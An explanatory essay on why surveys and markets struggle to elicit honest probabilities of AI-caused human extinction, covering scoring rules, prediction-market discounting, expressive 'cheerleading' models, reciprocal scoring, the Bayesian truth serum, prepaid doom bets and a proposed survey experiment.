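Prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, have trouble with much shorter waits. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) explains that a trader who thinks a 50-cent contract is worth 60 cents expects to make 10 cents whether the market closes tomorrow or in five years, but over five years she could earn more by investing the money elsewhere. Traders therefore avoid distant questions, and prices become less accurate. *Do Prediction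 Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?* (Page and Clemen, 2013) found that prices were fairly accurate near the deadline but biased far from it, with unlikely events overpriced.

Maresca estimates a much smaller bias, 0.72 percentage points for a two-year wait, compared with 4.7 to 10.9 points in Page and Clemen's data. The traders in Maresca's simulation were language models, so human traders may behave differently. But even a bias of 0.72 points would matter for a question about extinction, because it is nearly twice the probability that superforecasters gave.

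For a deadline in 2100, there would be no market. A "no extinction" contract would pay $1 in about 74 years. If other investments earn 4 percent a year, that dollar is worth between 5 and 6 cents today, even to someone certain that humanity will survive. An "extinction" contract would pay a dollar that nobody could spend, so it is worth nothing. Traders would have to put up a full dollar to create the two contracts, which together are worth less than 6 cents.

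Kalshi and Polymarket, the two largest prediction markets, now pay interest on open positions. In Maresca's simulation, interest removed about 83 percent of the loss of accuracy caused by the longer wait. In a market on extinction, interest could raise the price of the "no extinction" contract to nearly a dollar, but the "extinction" contract would still be worthless, so its price would fall toward zero whatever the traders believed.

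A distant deadline also reduces the risk of embarrassment. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the 2022 contest, the people most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term. The paper suggests that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views when no result was likely to embarrass them soon, which would be congenial inference. But someone who sincerely expects the danger to come from much more capable systems would also give low numbers for the next few years and high ones for the century.

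### What survival would prove

Humanity's survival to 2100 would barely distinguish a forecast of 3 percent from one of 0.4 percent, because both forecasters thought survival very likely. If we had considered the two forecasts equally likely to be right, survival should lower our confidence in the first only from 50 to 49.3 percent. Even if the forecasts were 20 and 0.12 percent, like those of the two camps in the Forecasting Research Institute's later study, our confidence in the higher one should fall only to about 44 percent.

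We can check a weather forecaster who says "10 percent chance of rain" by counting how often it rained on a few hundred days with that forecast. There is no comparable set of cases for human extinction. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that some proposed comparisons, such as animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, provide no evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

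Another option is to trust forecasters who did well on questions that have already been resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* tested this with the 2022 contest and found no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about existential risk, so the resolved questions give little reason to prefer either camp's estimate.

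A researcher can still pay a forecaster for an honest probability, even if she can't prove it right. She needs a scoring rule, a formula that sets the payment based on the probability he stated and what then happened. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) calls a rule "proper" if the forecaster expects to earn the most by stating exactly what he believes.

Many natural-looking rules fail this test. Suppose a rule pays a forecaster, in dollars, the probability he gave to the outcome that occurred. If he thinks an event has a 10 percent chance, he expects to earn 82 cents by saying so and 90 cents by saying zero. The quadratic rule, also called the Brier score, passes the test. If he states probability r, one version pays 1 − r² when the event does not happen and 1 − (1 − r)² when it does. He then expects 91 cents for saying 10 percent and 90 cents for saying zero.

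An honest answer earns the respondent a cent more on average than saying zero, but only because of what the rule pays if the event happens. If it doesn't happen, saying zero earns slightly more. When the event is extinction, he can't spend what he is paid if it happens, so someone who cares only about money should say zero.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend logarithmic scoring rules for existential risks, which distinguish better between very small probabilities. These rules impose an enormous penalty on anyone who calls an event impossible if it then happens. That penalty could not be collected after extinction either, because nobody would be alive.

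Kadane and Winkler (1988), in *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*, show that a forecaster's other stakes in an event can make his stated probability differ from his belief, if the value of an extra dollar to him depends on whether the event happens. Suppose a man thinks there is a 10 percent chance that his uninsured house will burn down, and a researcher pays him by the quadratic rule. If a dollar would be worth twice as much to him after a fire, his best answer is 18 percent, because that pays him more when he needs money most. If it would be worth half as much, his best answer is 5 percent, and if it would be worth nothing, his best answer is zero. Extinction is like the last case. A catastrophe with survivors could distort answers in either direction, depending on whether money still bought anything.

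### A payment that only survivors collect

Most people care about more than the money, so a payment that only survivors collect would not push every answer to zero. The model below illustrates how the payment might affect answers instead. It was developed for this reference and is not a published result. It adapts the cheerleading model of Bullock and colleagues to a question whose answer is a probability.

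Nora belongs to the worried camp and Victor is a sceptic, but privately both believe that extinction has probability q. Each of them chooses a stated probability r to make this total as large as possible:

−h(r − q)² + cr + s(1 − q)(1 − r²)

The first part is the discomfort of misreporting, which grows as the stated probability moves away from the belief, and h sets its strength. The second part is the pleasure of cheering. Nora enjoys giving a high number, so her c is positive, while Victor's is negative. The third part is the quadratic rule's payment if humanity survives, where s is the size of the payment and 1 − q is the chance of being alive to collect it. The total is largest when

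r = (hq + c/2) / (h + s(1 − q))

Suppose q is 0.10, h is 1, and c is 0.1 for Nora and −0.1 for Victor. The table gives their answers without payment and with s = 4. For comparison, it also gives their answers with an imaginary payment of the same size that they could spend whatever happened. With that payment, the best answer is q + c / (2(h + s)).

| | Nora | Victor | Gap in points | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
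| Their shared belief | 10% | 10% | 0 | 10% |
| Unpaid | 15% | 5% | 10 | 10% |
| Paid only if humanity survives | 3.3% | 1.1% | 2.2 | 2.2% |
| Paid whatever happens | 11% | 9% | 2 | 10% |

Paying only survivors cuts the gap between Nora's and Victor's answers by 78 percent, and paying in every outcome cuts it by 80 percent. A researcher who looked only at the gap could hardly tell the two payments apart. But paying in every outcome brings both answers close to what Nora and Victor believe, while paying only survivors pushes both far below it, making Victor's answer, which was already too low, much less honest.

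The gap would shrink even if nobody had been cheering. Suppose Nora sincerely believes 20 percent and Victor sincerely believes 4 percent, and c is zero for both. With the same payment to survivors, they would say 4.8 and 0.8 percent. The gap would fall by about 75 percent, and a researcher who interpreted this like an ordinary payment study would conclude that three quarters of the disagreement was expressive, even though all of it was sincere. So a shrinking gap is not by itself evidence that people have become more honest.

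In practice, the long delay would weaken this distortion. If Nora and Victor could collect only in 2100 and discounted the money by 4 percent a year, s would fall from 4 to about 0.22. With their shared belief of 10 percent, they would then answer 12.5 and 4.2 percent. These are not far from their unpaid answers, so the payment would also remove little of the cheering.

### The gap and the level

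Studies of partisan answers mostly measure how far apart Democrats and Republicans are, but people who use surveys about AI catastrophe usually want to know the average or typical probability that respondents give.

A distortion can greatly change the gap without changing the level. Without payment, Nora exaggerates by 5 points and Victor understates by 5, so their answers are 10 points apart but still average 10 percent. If only Nora distorted her answer, the average would be 12.5 percent. Equal distortions also don't cancel when the camps differ in size. If 60 percent of respondents were like Nora and 40 percent like Victor, the average would be 11 percent.

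Suppose one camp says 20 percent and the other says 4 percent. If a perfect method for removing expressive responding cut the gap by a quarter, about the average reduction in Graham's pooled studies of partisan answers, the gap would fall from 16 points to 12. We couldn't tell from this alone which camp would move.

| What respondents had been doing | Worried camp | Sceptics | Average of the two |
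|---|---|---|---|
| Answers before any correction | 20% | 4% | 12% |
| Only the worried camp exaggerated | 16% | 4% | 10% |
| Only the sceptics understated | 20% | 8% | 14% |
| Each camp distorted its answer by 2 points | 18% | 6% | 12% |
| Both camps overstated, the worried by more | 15% | 3% | 9% |

The answers in each corrected pair are 12 points apart, but so are 12 and 0 percent, or 50 and 38 percent. A researcher can therefore infer almost nothing from the size of the gap about where the center should be. She would need to know how far each camp moved and that its members moved toward their own beliefs. With unemployment, she can at least compare the answers with an official figure. That comparison can't prove that anyone is sincere, but it would show if payment had made both parties' answers badly wrong.

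The center of the answers also depends on whether people report the median or the mean. In the 2023 survey of AI experts, the median was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent. A few very high answers can raise the mean a lot without affecting the median. If some of those answers were expressive, they would distort the mean more than the median, but we can't tell from the survey whether they were.

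### Very small probabilities

The two kinds of survey also differ in what they ask for. Most of the partisan studies ask for a fact or a category, such as whether unemployment rose or fell, while surveys about AI catastrophe ask for a probability. Bullock and colleagues' model has only two answers, so a mild taste for cheering doesn't change the answer of someone who is fairly sure which one is correct. A probability question lets the same person exaggerate a little. Even the slightest taste for cheering raises Nora's answer somewhat, for example. Small distortions could therefore be more common in answers about AI, even if very few people say anything they would consider a lie.

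Some studies of partisan answers ask for numbers, but usually not ones close to the end of a scale. On Bullock and colleagues' unemployment scale, for example, people could easily err in both directions. Someone who thinks extinction has a 1 percent chance can answer at most 1 point too low but up to 99 points too high. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* describes this as an end-of-scale effect. Estimates of probabilities close to zero tend to err toward the middle of the scale, so people overestimate how likely rare events are.

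Careless answers can raise the average even when nobody cheers. Suppose everyone in a survey believes the chance of catastrophe is 1 percent, but one respondent in twenty clicks 50 percent without thinking. The average rises to about 3.5 percent. If both camps are equally careless, the gap between them doesn't grow, so the error wouldn't show up in a study of gaps. Cheering can also distort the average more in one direction, because answers can't go below zero. A sceptic who believes 1 percent can lower the average very little, while a worried respondent can raise it a great deal.

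Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock note that people tend to give too much weight to a tiny probability when a question draws attention to it, and to ignore it otherwise. Merely asking about extinction may therefore raise the probability people give it.

Estimates of extinction risk can depend heavily on the format of the question. In a survey alongside its 2022 contest, the Forecasting Research Institute asked college graduates for the probability, as a percentage, that AI would cause extinction by 2100. The median answer was 2 percent. In a follow-up with people from the same sample, the institute gave examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". The median was 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. The examples may have pulled the answers down, just as a percentage scale may pull them up. By comparison, the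 estimates from the worried and sceptical camps in the institute's later study differed by a factor of about 170.

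## What could replace payment on questions that never resolve?

A researcher can compare an answer about human extinction with other people's answers within days, though not with the outcome. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) divide forecasters with good records into two teams that can't communicate, and pay each forecaster more the closer she comes to the other team's median forecast. If she expects the other team to work hard and answer honestly, her best estimate of the truth is also her best guess at their median.

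### Predicting other people's forecasts

People could also agree on a bad answer. Karger and colleagues imagine that Anna, Bob and Charlie must forecast how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and win a prize only if their answers match. All three could say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search or 500 million after serious modeling. In each case, nobody gains by being the only one to change their answer. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious modeling, they have to do it too to win.

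This assumes that everyone who puts in the effort reaches the same estimate. The worried experts and sceptics who debated AI risk for the Forecasting Research Institute put in plenty of effort, and their estimates were still far apart at the end.

A forecaster also has a reason to ignore evidence that the other team hasn't seen. Karger and colleagues address this with large teams that share information. If each of 50 people has an independent 10 percent chance of finding an obscure article, there is only a 0.5 percent chance that all of them miss it.

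The researchers tested a version of the scheme in June 2021 with ten questions about the end of that month, on topics such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. They analyzed answers from 1,284 people on Prolific. One group competed for $100 prizes for accuracy, and another for the same prizes for coming closest to the forecasts of 17 superforecasters. In a control group, the researchers drew the winners at random.

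Reciprocal scoring reduced error about as much as scoring against outcomes did. Compared with the control group, the median error was 0.18 standard deviations smaller with reciprocal scoring and 0.19 smaller with scoring against outcomes. On a second measure, which also covered how much uncertainty people expressed, reciprocal scoring did somewhat less well, with an improvement of 0.19 compared with 0.29 for scoring against outcomes.

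Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out that this did not test two groups predicting each other. Participants may have assumed that the superforecasters would be close to the truth, and the superforecasters were competing for accuracy prizes. On a question about extinction by 2100, nobody's answers would be scored against an outcome.

Lehmann also describes an experiment by Pavel Atanasov and colleagues (2025) on forecasting unlikely events. Scoring people against a combination of other people's forecasts improved accuracy about as much as scoring them against outcomes did. This is encouraging for questions about small probabilities, but it doesn't show what would happen when people are loyal to opposing camps.

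The effect on answers about AI catastrophe would depend on whose median sets the payment. Nora and Victor, the worried and sceptical respondents in the earlier model, share a private belief of 10 percent. If a payment rewards closeness to a median that they expect to be m, the best answer becomes

r = (hq + c/2 + sm) / (h + s)

where q is the private belief, h the discomfort of misreporting, c the taste for cheering and s the size of the payment. The table uses the same values as before, with h = 1, s = 4 and c = 0.1 for Nora and −0.1 for Victor.

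| Median that sets the payment | Nora | Victor | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment | 15% | 5% | 10 |
| A panel they expect to say 10% | 11% | 9% | 2 |
| A panel they expect to say 0.4% | 3.3% | 1.3% | 2 |
| Their own camp, which they expect to say 15% and 5% | 15% | 5% | 10 |
| Their own camp, which they expect to say 25% and 1% | 23% | 1.8% | 21.2 |

With the first panel, reciprocal scoring has the same effect as an ordinary payment would if people could still spend the money after extinction. With the second panel, the gap between the two answers shrinks just as much, but both are far too low. Paying people to match their own camp either has no effect on expressive responding or increases it.

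The scheme can also hide sincere disagreement. Suppose Nora's sincere estimate is 20 percent and Victor's is 4 percent, neither wants to cheer, and both expect the panel to say 10 percent. They would answer 12 and 8.8 percent, which would shrink the gap between them by four fifths.

Researchers can ask for people's own probabilities without payment and pay only for separate predictions of what others will say. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 contest, treated such predictions as a separate skill. It offered bonuses to participants who both predicted others' forecasts accurately and wrote persuasive explanations, according to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

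Participants who were better at predicting others gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. This doesn't make the lower probabilities right, because people who assume others think as they do will predict them well if their own views are near the median. In their published analysis, Karger and colleagues found that the people most worried about AI overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts of AI risk, which is what this assumption would produce.

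### The Bayesian truth serum

Rewarding people for matching a median discourages unusual views. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, proposed a scheme without this bias. Each respondent gives an answer and also predicts what share of people will give each answer. Answers earn more if they turn out to be more common than respondents collectively predicted. The "information score" of an answer is

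log(actual share / geometric mean of the predicted shares)

where the geometric mean is an average based on multiplying the predictions instead of adding them. A second score rewards accurate predictions.

Suppose the question is whether AI has at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe this century. Everyone knows that either 20 or 40 percent of the population privately thinks the answer is "yes", and starts out thinking the two figures equally likely. A woman who thinks "yes" can treat her own view as evidence for the higher figure. By Bayes' rule, she gives that figure a probability of two thirds and predicts that 33 percent will say "yes". A man who thinks "no" gives the higher figure a probability of three sevenths and predicts that 29 percent will say "yes".

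If everyone else answers honestly and the sample is large, they can expect these information scores:

| | Says "yes" | Says "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Privately thinks "yes" | 0.05 | −0.06 |
| Privately thinks "no" | −0.10 | 0.01 |

Both earn more by telling the truth, even though the woman knows that she is in the minority.

The scores are less reliable when people's predictions vary widely. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), which applies Prelec's method to training language models, notes that this variation raises information scores. If half the respondents predict that 5 percent will say "yes" and half predict 45 percent, the ordinary average is 25 percent but the geometric mean is 15. If exactly 25 percent then say "yes", that answer scores 0.51 and "no" scores 0.04, even though the average prediction was correct. In a survey on AI, where people may have very different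 ideas of what others think, this could favor rare answers for no good reason.

Karger and colleagues cite experiments by Frank and colleagues (2017) in which the method made answers to online surveys more honest. But Lehmann, who reviewed more than 25 schemes for questions without a checkable answer, calls the evidence that they work "limited and generally weak". He blames their complexity, because an incentive can't work as intended if respondents don't understand what earns them money. Researchers could tell people that honest answers pay best, but any improvement might then come from the instruction rather than the payment, and an unpaid request for honesty might also improve answers.

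### When respondents expect cheering

Both schemes work only if respondents expect the people whose answers determine their payment to be honest. Suppose everyone in the yes-or-no example gives their camp's answer instead of their own. A member of the worried camp who privately puts the risk at 2 percent can use her membership as evidence of how large the camp is. The calculation is the same as before, with camps in place of private beliefs, so the truth serum gives her a higher expected payment for her camp's answer, "yes" (0.05), than for her own, "no" (−0.06).

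Americans expect partisans to give different answers, at least about inflation. For *We Think That They Think* (2026), Kamdar, Ray and Ulate asked people on Prolific to forecast inflation and to predict what a typical Democrat and a typical Republican would forecast. In 2023, Republicans expected about 2 points more inflation than Democrats did. In April 2025, under Trump, Republicans expected about 3 points less than Democrats did. On average, members of both parties correctly predicted which party would expect more inflation both times, but they overstated the gap. In 2025, the gap they predicted was more than twice the real one.

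People also tended to see their own forecasts as more moderate than their party's. If Nora makes the same mistake about the worried camp, she might expect its members to say 25 percent when they actually say 15. Paying her to match them could then make her answer more extreme, as in the last row of the earlier table.

This evidence is limited because people can expect Democrats and Republicans to disagree without suspecting either of cheering, and many may not know which party's supporters give higher answers about AI. A week before the 2024 election, Democrats and Republicans differed even in their views of the inflation gap, apparently because each side expected its own candidate to win.

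A researcher could instead reward people for matching a panel that both camps trust to be honest, but she would have trouble finding one. Superforecasters and experts gave very different estimates in the 2022 contest, so her choice of panel would affect how high or low people's answers were.

Asking respondents to predict a panel's forecasts could discourage cheerleading if they trust the panel. It could also reduce congenial inference by making them think about how outsiders see the evidence. But the answers would be a poor measure of respondents' own beliefs, because honest dissenters would also have to move their answers toward the panel's.

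### Paying for an earlier event

Researchers can also pay for a forecast of something that will happen sooner and bears on the long-term risk. Suppose the event is a disaster caused by AI that kills at least 1,000 people by 2030. A respondent's overall probability of extinction should then equal

P(disaster) × P(extinction if disaster) + P(no disaster) × P(extinction if no disaster)

Nora might honestly give the disaster a 20 percent chance, and extinction a 30 percent chance if the disaster happens and 5 percent if it doesn't. Her total probability of extinction is then 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 10 percent. A proper scoring rule gives her a reason to be honest about the disaster. But if she reports 55 percent instead of 30, her total rises to 15 percent and she loses nothing, because no one can score her estimate of extinction given the disaster. Congenial inference can affect that estimate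 for the same reason.

The 2022 contest's results suggest that most of the disagreement may be about long-term questions. The contest's report, as quoted in the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, describes "surprisingly high levels of agreement on 45 shorter-run indicators" between the participants most and least worried about AI. If both groups make similar short-term forecasts, paying them for accuracy on those forecasts can do little to narrow the gap between their long-term ones.

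When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the contest's 172 questions had known answers. On the four about AI's performance on tests and competitions, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts 24.6 percent. For example, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6 percent.

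Superforecasters and experts were nevertheless about equally accurate across all the questions. Experts were further off than superforecasters on the cost of green hydrogen and the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would remove from the air. Those errors are weak evidence about the judgment of AI experts, but four AI questions are also a small sample. A sceptic who underestimated AI's mathematical ability can accept the result and still doubt that such systems will kill anyone.

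Researchers could partly check the link by interviewing people again after a disaster. If Nora had said that a disaster would raise her probability of extinction to 30 percent, she should now say about 30. If she says 12, she may have exaggerated earlier, or learned something reassuring from how the disaster unfolded. The second interview would also be unpaid, but it would make an invented link harder to maintain.

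### Paying the pessimist first

Bets like Caplan's with Yudkowsky, in which the optimist pays first, avoid the problem of collecting money after the end of the world. The odds might seem to imply that Yudkowsky puts the chance of doom above 50 percent, because he received $100 for certain and must repay $200 only if the world survives to 2030. But money in 2017 was also useful sooner. If he discounts later money at a rate i per year for reasons unrelated to AI, the bet is worth taking when

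p > 1 − (1 + i)¹³ / 2

where p is his probability that the world ends in time to cancel the debt. The table also gives the threshold for Caplan's second bet, with Greg Colbourn, assuming that 3.8 years remained.

| Discount rate above inflation | Least p for the first bet | Least p for the second bet |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% | 46% |
| 4% | 17% | 42% |
| 5.5% | None | 39% |
| 10% | None | 28% |

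Most of what the first bet seemed to reveal disappears if the discount rate changes modestly. Caplan regards that bet mainly as a wager that real interest rates will stay below 5.5 percent. The second bet is more informative because its deadline is closer.

Ordinary loans also complicate the comparison, because a bank can't collect after extinction either. Someone who expects the world to end should therefore prefer a bank loan at 4 percent to Caplan's terms, however large p is. He would accept Caplan's money only if he couldn't borrow enough elsewhere or wanted to make a public statement.

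Trust matters more to the optimist, who pays first. If Caplan thought there was a one-in-five chance that nobody would repay him, the promised $200 would be worth $160 on average, and his expected return would fall from 5.5 to about 3.7 percent a year. An optimist might therefore refuse a bet because he doubts the borrower, even if he is sure that humanity will survive. The agreement makes Yudkowsky's main heir responsible for the debt, but only if that person inherits more than $200 from him.

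The bet also covers less than "AI catastrophe". Caplan wins if any biological humans are still on the Earth's surface, even if they have lost control of their future. He also wins if a person deliberately uses an AI under their control to end the world.

Even without these problems, one bet would show only whether each person's probability was above or below a threshold. Before another bet, Colbourn said that human-level AI was zero to five years away and would bring doom with about 90 percent probability, while his opponent put the annual risk of extinction at one in ten million (*I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*). Both accepted the same terms, and they would have done so with much less extreme beliefs.

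A prepaid bet can discourage cheerleading by the worried camp, because someone who privately expects to survive also expects to have to repay the money. It does less to reduce congenial inference, since people can be sincerely overconfident even when their own money is at stake. To use such bets in a survey, researchers would have to pay thousands of respondents now and collect from them years later.

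### Changing the survey instead

Three cheaper additions don't require the question to resolve or anyone to collect a debt. One is a request for honesty, which addresses deliberate misreporting, though earlier experiments suggest that its average effect on partisan gaps is small. The request could tell respondents to give the number they really believe, even if it seems to help the other side. People who unknowingly reasoned their way to a congenial conclusion would already be answering honestly, so the request would change their answers only if it also made them think again.

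A "don't know" option helps identify guesses, but researchers shouldn't pay people to choose it on questions that never resolve. Bullock and colleagues paid for "don't know" but paid more for correct answers, which is impossible when answers can't be checked. Without the larger payment, anyone who wanted money would say "don't know", including people with firm views. Even an unpaid option changes whose answers are averaged. If the least certain people would have given the lowest numbers but choose "don't know" instead, the average rises without anyone becoming more honest. Researchers should therefore report how many people chose "don't know" and ask them separately for a best guess.

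The third addition is a question the survey would otherwise leave out about AI policy or AI companies, such as whether the companies are reckless. Asking it could reduce both deliberate exaggeration and the less conscious habit of using the risk question to judge the industry, unless it mainly reminds people of frightening stories or of their side's position.

### Do people act on what they say?

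Researchers could also check whether people act as if they believe their answers. Caplan says he has never met an AI "doomer" who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy his final years, and argues that anyone who took the pessimistic view seriously would do so.

Whether saving for retirement is evidence against someone's stated belief in AI catastrophe depends on the probability and date they gave. If a woman thinks there is a 20 percent chance of catastrophe by 2100, spread evenly over time, that implies an annual risk of about 0.3 percent and a 91 percent chance of no catastrophe in the next 30 years. She should therefore save for retirement almost as usual, and doing so doesn't show that her answer of 20 percent was insincere.

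Caplan's check is fairer to someone like Colbourn, who expected doom within years. But a commenter who appears to be Colbourn wrote about his €10,000 bet that he could borrow only against cryptocurrency, at about 10 percent interest that might rise above 15 percent (*I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*). He did take the money that both optimists offered him, which is consistent with his stated view, although he also valued the publicity.

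Colbourn's opponent had come to doubt the value of reducing existential risk and says he arranged the bet to raise more money for animal welfare. His giving fits his stated probability. For most people, donations also depend on what they value and whether they think money would help. Someone who sees a 1 percent chance of extinction might give a lot because so many lives are at stake, while someone else might say 30 percent and give nothing because he feels powerless.

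Careers are no easier to interpret. A researcher may work on AI safety because she fears catastrophe, but her salary and colleagues may also give her reasons to stay worried. An engineer at an AI company has similar reasons to stay skeptical. Behavior could expose some cheerleaders if their choices clearly conflicted with their stated beliefs, but it can't separate unbiased beliefs from congenial ones, because people act on both.

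### A possible experiment

Researchers could combine several of these methods in one survey. A month beforehand, they would ask people which party they belong to and whether they want AI development to slow down, so that the treatments couldn't affect those answers. They would then randomly assign people to five groups and ask everyone for the probability, as a percentage, that AI will cause human extinction by 2100.

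| Group | What comes before the question | What a smaller gap between camps would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Nothing | (Comparison group) |
| Honesty | A request for the number they really believe, even if it helps the other side | Deliberate misreporting |
| Reasons | A request to write one reason for a higher number and one for a lower number | Congenial inference |
| Opinion first | Questions about slowing AI down and trusting AI companies | People had been using the probability to express those opinions |
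| Reminder | Neutral questions about how often they use AI and read about it | Thinking about the topic changes answers by itself |

If the gap shrinks in the "opinion first" group but not in the "reminder" group, a reminder of the topic can't explain the change. If it shrinks equally in the "honesty" and "reasons" groups, the experiment can't separate misreporting from congenial inference, because an honesty request may also prompt more careful thought. A change only in the "honesty" group would favor misreporting, and a change only in the "reasons" group would favor congenial inference.

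Researchers would offer every respondent a "don't know" option, then ask those who chose it for their best guess. If the camps differ mainly in these guesses, much of the gap between them reflects guessing rather than conviction.

The survey would end with two paid questions, so that they couldn't affect the unpaid answer. The first would pay respondents for predicting the median answers of both camps in the control group. If the treatments change only the answers of people who know which camp gives higher numbers, this would support an expressive explanation, though those people probably also follow AI news more closely.

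The second would be a forecast about AI that resolves within a year, such as whether a large AI company will report pausing a training run for safety reasons. A random half of each group would earn money under a proper scoring rule. If payment narrowed the gap between camps on this forecast but none of the unpaid treatments narrowed the gap on extinction, those treatments might be too weak. If neither payment nor the unpaid treatments had an effect, sincere disagreement would be more likely on both questions.

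The study would have to be large. Suppose answers within each camp have a standard deviation of 25 points and each group contains 1,000 people from each camp. The margin of error on the difference between two groups' gaps would be about 3 points. If the original gap were 16 points, researchers would detect a reduction of a quarter, or 4 points, about seven times in ten. That requires 10,000 people with a clear position on AI. Most of the public may not have one, so the first survey would have to reach many more people.

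Researchers should also report how far each camp moved, since the gap alone doesn't show which side had been distorting its answers. If both camps' numbers were lower by similar amounts in the "honesty" group, the gap would hardly change, but the average in an ordinary poll would still be too high.
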